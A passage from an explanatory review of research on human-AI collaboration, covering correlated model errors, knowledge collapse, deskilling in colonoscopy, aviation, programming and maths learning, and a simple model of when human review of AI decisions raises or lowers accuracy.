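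Using different companies' models may not restore much independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors always rose and fell together. Similar training data could explain this.

But these correlations probably overstate how alike the models are. The study measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome was the same for every model. Three forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that two models that both solve the easy questions and fail the hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if neither influences the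 other. Whether models agree too much therefore depends on how much agreement one would expect from the questions alone.

Shared errors can also do harm where nobody votes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), as summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), showed that even when a scoring rule looks like the best choice to each decision-maker, society can be worse off if they all use it than if they had relied on less precise but independent assessments. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but that helps little if both use the same rule.

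### Knowledge collapse

People who work a problem out for themselves often teach others something. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug may post the solution online, and a doctor who puzzles over a difficult case may add to what other doctors know. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens to this shared knowledge when AI gives people less reason to work problems out themselves.

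In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, which a community shares, and context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms. People's effort produces both kinds, but they are rewarded only for the context-specific knowledge, because one person adds very little to the community's general knowledge. AI supplies context-specific advice, so people make less effort and add less to general knowledge. Having less general knowledge then makes effort even less rewarding.

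General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. The model measures it as precision, which is 1 divided by the remaining uncertainty, and updates it in each period:

*1 ÷ next period's knowledge = 1 ÷ (current knowledge + what people learn now) + change in the world.*

Suppose knowledge is measured as 1 divided by uncertainty and starts at 1. In each period, learning adds 1 to knowledge, and then change in the world adds 0.5 to uncertainty. Learning raises knowledge to 2, which lowers uncertainty to 0.5. Change in the world then raises uncertainty back to 1, so knowledge returns to 1. If AI leads people to learn only half as much, knowledge falls to about 0.86 in the next period and eventually settles at about 0.78. It would collapse only if people responded to the decline by learning less and less.

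The outcome depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, knowledge settles at a lower level, as in the example. If it reduces effort by more than 4%, a community whose knowledge falls below a critical level loses the rest, and once the AI's accuracy passes a threshold, this happens whatever level the community starts from. In both cases, making the AI more accurate benefits people up to a point, beyond which the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the better advice. Sharing human knowledge more effectively always helps.

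These results depend on strong assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that context-specific advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge, but an investor can follow a good recommendation without understanding how bonds work. In their basic model, AI also adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi object that AI already adds to it, citing AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this with a version of the model in which AI generates knowledge. In that version, the stock of general knowledge never falls to zero, but better advice still reduces it unless AI is a perfect substitute for human learning.

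Nobody has measured how strongly people's effort to learn responds to the quality of AI in practice, and Kallel and El Louadi expect the response to vary between occupations. Licences, reputations and legal liability give doctors and lawyers reasons to keep learning, while people in less regulated work may have little reason to do so once the AI is good enough.

The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which both papers cite, found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may be doing the same reasoning in private chats or on company websites. If so, they may still be thinking as hard as before, but others can learn from the answers only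 if someone publishes them or an AI company trains a later model on them.

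## Whether skills fade, or never form, when AI does the work

Most of the experiments described so far tested people while an AI was advising them. To find out whether someone has lost a skill, researchers have to take the AI away and measure how well the person does the task alone. The argument's third premise, that judgement fades or never forms when people do not exercise it, depends on these tests, and there are few good ones.

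Relying on AI can harm a person's skills in several ways. Deskilling is losing a skill because a tool now does the work. For example, a radiologist who has used AI for five years may read scans less well without it than they did before. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start. Mis-skilling is learning the tool's errors as fact. For example, a trainee whose AI often marks harmless shadows as tumours may keep making the same mistake without the AI.

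To show deskilling, researchers need to test the same people without AI before and after a period of using it. They also need a comparison group that worked without AI over the same months, since patients and workloads change too. People who never learned a skill have no earlier score to compare with, so the best test for never-skilling is to randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI and then examine everyone without it. Tests for mis-skilling have to include cases the tool got wrong, to see whether people repeat its mistakes. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that deskilling is the most visible of these harms because a doctor's assessment results get worse.

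AI companies have enormous records of how people use their products, but Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that these records contain tasks and outputs and don't show whether users are becoming more capable of doing the tasks independently.

### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Hospitals judge a doctor's performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

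*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool was introduced, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

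This was an observational study of past records from ordinary practice, with no comparison group of doctors who carried on without AI. Anything else that changed at the end of 2021 could therefore have caused the fall.

Patients in the later period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and the doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but only 15% of younger ones. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, which hardly altered the result. However, the reason for the examination was missing from the records in more than a third of cases, so no adjustment could fully account for it. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, regards the differences between the patients as a major concern.

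The doctors were also busier. The centres went from 795 colonoscopies to 1,382 because Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more people from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by Science Media Centre España, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas whether or not AI had been introduced. Budzyń and colleagues accept that the workload could have affected the result. They had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when doctors do most of the searching, so they could not check those times for signs of hurry.

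Budzyń and colleagues deliberately chose a short period of three months, reasoning that the abilities of such experienced doctors would not change much in that time for unrelated reasons. For the same reason, it would be surprising if AI had destroyed those abilities so quickly. According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, Osmani thinks the doctors may instead have behaved differently when the AI was off. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors lost vigilance rather than skill and might recover it within days, although the effect on patients examined without AI would be the same.

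On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, still below the 28.4% from before the tool arrived. If doctors had merely slackened when the tool was off, they should have done at least as well as before when it was on. Perhaps their searching had got worse and the AI made up only part of the difference, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The gap is also small enough to be due to chance.

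*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) further objects that doctors found no fewer advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, per examination, and that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The rate was about 0.06 in each period. But the counts were small, roughly 49 before and 41 after, so they could hide a moderate decline. An inattentive doctor would also probably miss small growths first.

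In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed that the doctors were shifting their skill to other tasks. A doctor who leaves spotting growths to AI may concentrate on exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. That would be a benefit, but none of the outcomes in the study improved. In reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

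Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since reported a prospective trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Their detection rates are the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish rates.

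| Share of examinations with a finding | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly worse. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial is evidence against an effect as large as the Polish estimate but not against a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. A lapse in vigilance could appear when doctors alternate and wear off once they stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may never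 have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors gained around two years of practice during the trial, and what they learned could have hidden some loss of skill.

Trainees are most at risk of never-skilling, but for them the Polish evidence points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after qualifying. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and took about a minute longer per examination. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts had taught them to look more thoroughly. The study covered 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned, so one gifted trainee could account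 for much of the difference. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, found that AI helps trainees while they are using it, and named its effect on their later unaided work as the priority for research.

### Years of automation in accounting and aviation

Three months of AI use is weak evidence about the effects of a decade, and the longest experience comes from older software. In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, Rinta-Kahila told Scientific American in *Is AI ruining our skills?*. The study had no comparison group, but one was hardly necessary to show that the accountants could not do the tasks. The study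 does not show how quickly they could relearn them.

Airline pilots are a better-studied case, since they have flown with autopilots for decades and researchers can test their skills in a simulator. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

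Casner and colleagues (2014) tested which skills last by putting 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and taking away the automation in stages. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was rusty but mostly intact. They had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who said their minds wandered while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks. The study was small and again had no group that had never used automation. Still, it suggests that the skills most at risk are the mental ones, which AI now takes over in offices and clinics.

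### Learning to program with an assistant

The clearest experiment on never-skilling is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

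The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably how they learned. They learned more even though four of the 26 ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with the assistant finished. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

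Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
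| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged about 69%, as good as the group without AI, while the 12 in the top three averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations may have protected learning, but the programmers chose their own way of working, and the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. Each row also includes very few people. The random assignment supports only the overall result, that having the assistant reduced learning on average.

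The programmers took the quiz straight after the tasks, and Anthropic notes that it may not predict longer-term skill. A programmer who uses Trio for a year will meet many more errors and may learn from them. But the assistant in the study was GPT-4o in a chat window, so the programmers had to read its code and put it in place themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to learn even less with agents that do the work without step-by-step questions, which is how many programmers now use AI.

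Unaided performance is becoming hard to measure. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and in a later one a quarter did. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and record participants' screens to get a comparison group that worked without AI.

Mis-skilling has attracted less research. In experiments by Vicente and Matute (2023), volunteers classified images of tissue for signs of an invented disease, some of them with advice from an AI that kept making the same type of mistake. When the volunteers later worked without the AI, those who had received its advice still made that mistake more often than those who hadn't. None had medical knowledge to help them spot the AI's errors. A trained doctor might resist better, but a beginner in any subject would have the same disadvantage as the volunteers.

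### Learning mathematics with AI

The best-known school experiment found both harm to learning and a way to avoid most of it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Turkey maths practice sessions. Some pupils had only their notes and textbooks, some could also use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a guarded version that gave hints and was instructed not to reveal the answer.

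| | Practice score compared with no AI | Later exam score, without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, so some of them may have learned its mistakes. The guarded tutor's instructions included the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common errors. Its advantage could therefore come from accuracy as well as from refusing to give answers, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The guarded tutor more than doubled pupils' practice scores, but they did no better in the exam than pupils with a textbook.

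Later experiments have found similar short-term harm among adults. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, about half of them with an AI that would give the solution if they typed "answer?". Both groups then worked on identical problems alone, and the people who had used AI solved fewer and gave up sooner. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. This evidence is much weaker, because people who find the puzzles hard may be more likely to ask for help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes more generally that results like these do not establish a durable loss of skill.

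Learning losses are most consistent where AI gives people finished answers and they then have to do the same kind of task without it. The guarded tutor did no measurable harm, so AI use does not always reduce learning, even in the short term.

### Skills that people may not need

A person can lose a skill without being harmed. Rinta-Kahila mentions that satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their way, but few drivers have reason to regret it, because the phone nearly always works and a wrong turn adds only a few minutes to the trip. Van de Sande and colleagues make the same argument about calculators and autopilots, and say that reallocating skill becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent or misleading.

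Outages alone are rarely a strong reason to worry. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. Suppose AI use does lower unaided detection by 6 points, the drop seen in Poland, and the tool is out of service for 1% of examinations. Among 1,000 patients, doctors would find adenomas in about 79 more people while the tool was working and miss them in fewer than one more person during outages. The tool would have to be out of service more than 57% of the time to do net harm.

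Budzyń and colleagues give a reason to doubt the 8-point gain in that calculation. The doctors in the trials' comparison groups may have been using AI on other days, and so performing below their old standard. If their rate had already fallen by 6 points, the true gain from AI would be only 2 points, and the losses during outages would outweigh it if AI were unavailable more than 25% of the time. At Zhou's own hospital, a trial of AI found no gain, so there would be no benefit to offset any loss of unaided skill there.

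Averages are also a bad guide where a single failure can kill hundreds of people. An airline pilot may need to land without automation only once in a career, but must be able to do it. People in other jobs also need to handle unusual cases. An AI may handle ordinary tax returns perfectly but fail on a rare type of trust, and an accountant who no longer does the ordinary returns will have less practice to draw on when that trust comes up. The problem is worse for newcomers, particularly if employers also cut the junior jobs where people learn the work.

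The need to check the AI itself is more frequent than either, because it arises whenever the tool is in use. A lost skill matters here to the extent that the check requires it. A driver who can't plan a route can still see that the road ahead ends in a river, but a programmer who can't find errors in code has no such easy test. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people with the assistant learned least about finding errors. Casner's pilots kept their hand-flying skills but had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, which a pilot must know to notice that the autopilot is flying the wrong way.

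## What a human reviewer adds to an AI's decisions

The fourth premise of the argument is that a reviewer who always agrees with an AI adds nothing. That is true almost by definition, but most reviewers disagree sometimes, which can make the decisions better or worse depending on how accurate the AI is and which of its answers they change.

### When review raises accuracy

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The final decisions are right when the AI was right and the reviewer left its answer alone, or when the AI was wrong and the reviewer put it right:

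*accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d.*

The reviewer therefore helps only if (1 − a)d is greater than af. The table shows the results for three AIs when the reviewer corrects 30% of their errors and spoils 2% of their right answers.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Errors corrected per 1,000 decisions | Right answers spoilt per 1,000 decisions | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 18 | 91.2% |
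| 94% | 18 | 19 | 93.9% |
| 98% | 6 | 20 | 96.6% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. To improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time, *d* must be more than nine times as large as *f*. At 98%, *d* must be more than 49 times as large.

If each review costs $3 and review raises accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, the employer pays $250 for each error avoided (3 ÷ 0.012), so review is worthwhile only if an error costs more than that. With the AI that is right 98% of the time, review would add errors as well as expense.

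Automation bias lowers *d*, because the reviewer lets errors through, and algorithm aversion raises *f*. An employer who only urges reviewers to be more sceptical may raise both *d* and *f*, which improves decisions when the AI is poor but worsens them when it is good.

The share of errors that a reviewer catches can also change when the AI does. In the emissions experiment, workers caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and makes equal numbers of these two errors. If reviewers correct them at those rates and spoil 2% of right answers, review raises accuracy by about 3.9 percentage points. If the developers then eliminate the wrong digits, the AI's own accuracy rises to 95%, but review now lowers accuracy by about a third of a point, because the only errors left are ones that people rarely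 notice.

### What reviewers have done in experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. People with AI usually did better than people alone. But on average, the combination did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than people alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Combinations also did worse on decisions than on creating content. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so nearly all of them used weaker AI than people use now.

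In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derived conditions under which a human and a machine together do better than either alone, and checked them against seven clinical studies. In each study, doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The published counts are enough to calculate *d* and *f*.

| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors corrected (*d*) | Right AI answers spoilt (*f*) |
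|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% |
| Small bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% |

The combination beat both the doctors and the AI only in the bottom three rows, where the doctors on their own were slightly better than the AI. Campagner and colleagues describe the other four as a "dominance trap", in which a much better AI discourages people from correcting it, but the counts suggest a different explanation. Doctors reading knee scans corrected 66% of the AI's errors, a higher share than the doctors assessing ulcerative colitis did. They still made the AI's results worse because their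 final answer was wrong in a fifth of the cases it had got right. In 238 of those 249 cases, the doctor had started with a wrong answer and kept it. This is under-reliance, and the study design may have encouraged it by giving doctors their own answer to defend.

The doctors in the bottom two rows were the most successful reviewers. If they went on correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones at the same rates, they would still lower the accuracy of any AI that was right more than about 88% of the time. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, so the researchers chose which answers were wrong.

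### Whether a better AI makes people careless

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argued that *d* falls as an AI improves, because people put in less effort. In the model, a recruiter can either make the effort to investigate a job applicant and learn the truth, or rely on the AI. Suppose the effort is worthwhile only when the AI leaves more than a 10% chance of a mistake. The recruiter is always right with a useless AI, because they investigate everyone, and with a perfect AI, because they can rely on it. With an AI in between, the recruiter might not investigate an applicant who has a 92% chance of being suitable. If the recruiter accepts all such applicants, 8% of those decisions will be wrong. Accuracy can therefore fall as the AI gets better, before it rises again.

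In Dell'Acqua's model, people who make an effort never make mistakes, so anything that makes them rely less on the AI must improve their decisions. He assumed this for simplicity and expects a similar dip if effort improves accuracy without guaranteeing it. But in that case, extra effort can also lead people to overrule an AI that was right.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 applications for a software job, deciding whether each applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AIs, and those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. The table covers the last 32 applications, after a practice period, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

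| | No AI | Weaker AI | Better AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI alone | – | 75% | 85% | more than 99% |
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds spent on each application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the better AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one, and Dell'Acqua concluded that they also judged applicants less accurately. The evidence on time is strong, but accuracy differed by only one point, which could easily be chance. The difference was clearer only on a score that also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision, and even that difference was of borderline statistical significance.

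The first column also shows that recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, which complicates the idea that the better AI made them less attentive. The weaker AI made recruiters slower, perhaps because they had to work out when to believe it.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same results. The better AI would have scored 85% if the recruiters had accepted all its recommendations, but their changes lowered the score to 74%. By the formula, they must have replaced at least one in eight of its correct recommendations with wrong answers, even if they corrected none of its errors. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI overruled it about 15% of the time, although they had read that it was almost always right. Collins argues that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like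 this one instead of trying to keep them alert.

Collins also doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the same difference in accuracy. The instructions gave different percentages for the two AIs and also described them in different words, so either the percentages or the wording could have affected the recruiters. The task also suited an algorithm, because recruiters saw only part of each application and could not speak to the applicant, while engineers had built the AIs from the same survey data.

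Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, used hospital records to follow nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12%.

Radiologists may have disagreed with the AI less often because they grew complacent or because they learned. Suppose 10% of the AI's flags are false alarms. Radiologists who reject 30% of flags must be rejecting at least 20 real clots in every 100 flags, while those who reject 12% could be rejecting the false alarms and almost nothing else. The rate of disagreement can therefore fall because *d* has fallen, *f* has fallen, or both. Patient deaths did not change, but mortality is too blunt a measure to pick up a small number of missed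 clots. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

### Why people gain little from good advice

People who underuse good advice may distrust the AI or have too much confidence in themselves. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) examined how people combine an AI's information with their own. The researchers asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. They judged accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five specialists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.

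The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions influenced them but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure. It also made uncertain radiologists more accurate and confident ones less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came from the same X-ray. To see why the second mistake matters, suppose half of the patients being X-rayed have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates a 70% chance that one patient has it, and the AI also gives 70% because of the same shadow. The combined chance is still 70%. It would be about 84% if the two estimates were based on independent evidence, so a radiologist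 who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation becomes too confident.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how much this double counting could matter. If the AI has mostly different information from the person, even a weak AI helps. If their information partly overlaps, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a strong one improves them. If it overlaps almost completely, showing the AI's advice to the person is never the best choice, and the employer should use either the person or the AI alone. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it. The model is theoretical and does not predict when that will happen in any particular job.

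The radiology experiment led to similar advice. Because the radiologists combined the information badly, the best arrangement sent most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few to a radiologist with AI. If they had combined the information correctly, many more cases would have gone to radiologists with AI, so better training could change which arrangement is best.

### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure of

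Selective automation lets the AI decide the cases it is sure of and sends the rest to people. The formula shows why this can work. An AI that is right 90% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time on the cases it is unsure about. On those cases, a reviewer needs a *d* only one and a half times as large as *f*, instead of nine times.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with ordinary Americans who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned money for right answers. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often such statements were true. Under selective automation, the AI decided whenever the adjusted probability was below about a third or above about 70%.

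| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI when sure, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when sure, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Selective automation was the most accurate arrangement and saved more than half of the human time. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they still had to judge made almost no further difference. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI rather than having them work on the same ones.

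People put less work into a statement when the AI's prediction was confident, but still gave it too little weight. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave a 50% chance. Yet they would have been more accurate on the statements with confident predictions if they had followed the AI. The main reason they underused the AI in this experiment was overconfidence in their own judgement. Of the statements that they called definitely true, 16% were false. The radiologists, by contrast, underrated the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice.

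Comparing the AI with these fact-checkers was not a demanding test. About 65% of the statements were true, so someone who called every statement true would have done nearly as well as people working without AI. The task also gave people little information that a model could not find.

In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated results for a much better model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. The AI alone would get 86.4% right. People who saw its probabilities and decided every case would get 83.0%, and the best form of selective automation would get 86.7%. That form would still leave about 14% of statements to people, but they would be only slightly better than the model on most of them. These projections assume people would respond to the new model as they did to GPT-4o's probabilities in 2024. They may also understate the model's accuracy, because the answer key was wrong or ambiguous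 in 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined.

Selective automation depends on knowing when the AI is likely to be right, and its own confidence may be a poor guide. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) studied a system in which one AI answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers. Simple rules that released an answer after consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% error limit or released at most 1.3% of answers. Cho and Sun's method uses human experts' verdicts on a sample of answers to set a passing score that keeps errors within the limit. With enough expert verdicts, the system could release about 24% of answers without review, leaving the rest for people to handle. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

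### Large gaps and different strengths

In some tasks, AI is now so far ahead of people that a reviewer would need to be unusually selective about when to overrule it to help. Microsoft published a study in *Science* in October 2026 that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

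A physician reviewing the system on the hard cases would need a *d* about five times as large as *f* to break even (83 ÷ 17). The two scores are not enough to determine whether physicians would manage this, because they do not include how often physicians were right on the cases the system got wrong. But a physician who is usually wrong when working alone has to know when not to overrule the system. In the earlier trial, doctors using GPT-4 scored 76% while the model alone scored 92%, which suggests that many doctors do not know this.

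People did better in a quiz tournament. In Gor, Sung and colleagues' *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of experienced quiz players agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs, and then made a final choice. The players alone got 42.8% of questions right, and an AI picked at random got 59.4%. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have scored 77.6%. The teams scored higher still, at 81.7%, partly because discussion sometimes led players to the right answer when neither they nor the AIs had it at first.

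The players were much less accurate than the AIs, so this is an exception to the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found, probably because people and AI knew different things. The question writers had chosen subjects so that each side could cover the other's weaknesses, such as precise facts for the AIs and cultural references for the players. Having two AIs also helped, because the players knew to think again when the AIs disagreed. During the tournament, the players got better at choosing the right answer in these cases, and their success rate rose from 27% to 75%.

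Real work may not divide so neatly between people and AIs. The AIs used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind current ones, and a better model would probably leave fewer gaps for people to fill. Even these players failed to switch in 64.5% of cases when one AI agreed with their wrong answer and the other had the right one.

### What average accuracy leaves out

An employer might keep a reviewer who lowers average accuracy if the reviewer prevents a few very expensive errors. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, of which 19 cost $100 each and one costs $100,000. The reviewer from the first table corrects about six of the ordinary errors, changes about 20 right answers to wrong ones at $100 each, and charges $3,000. Review loses about $4,400 before counting the severe error. Review is still worthwhile if the reviewer has more than a 4.4% chance of catching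 that error.

Reviewers can probably do better than 4.4% in some jobs. In the NHS mammogram study, readers who worked with AI found 39% of the cancers the AI missed. They had found 71% of the same cancers without AI, so most of the benefit of a second opinion might come from people who have not seen the AI's answer. However, most cases in that study had cancer, and readers may be less watchful when cancer is rare.

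The argument also fails if reviewers cause disasters of their own, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they shot down an airliner despite correct information from their combat system. In the $100,000 example, if one in 20 of the answers the reviewer spoils leads to an equally severe error, the reviewer causes about one disaster for each one the AI causes. Review then loses money even if the reviewer catches every severe error the AI makes. An employer therefore needs to measure *d* and *f* separately for severe errors, but these are usually too rare for a small trial to do that.

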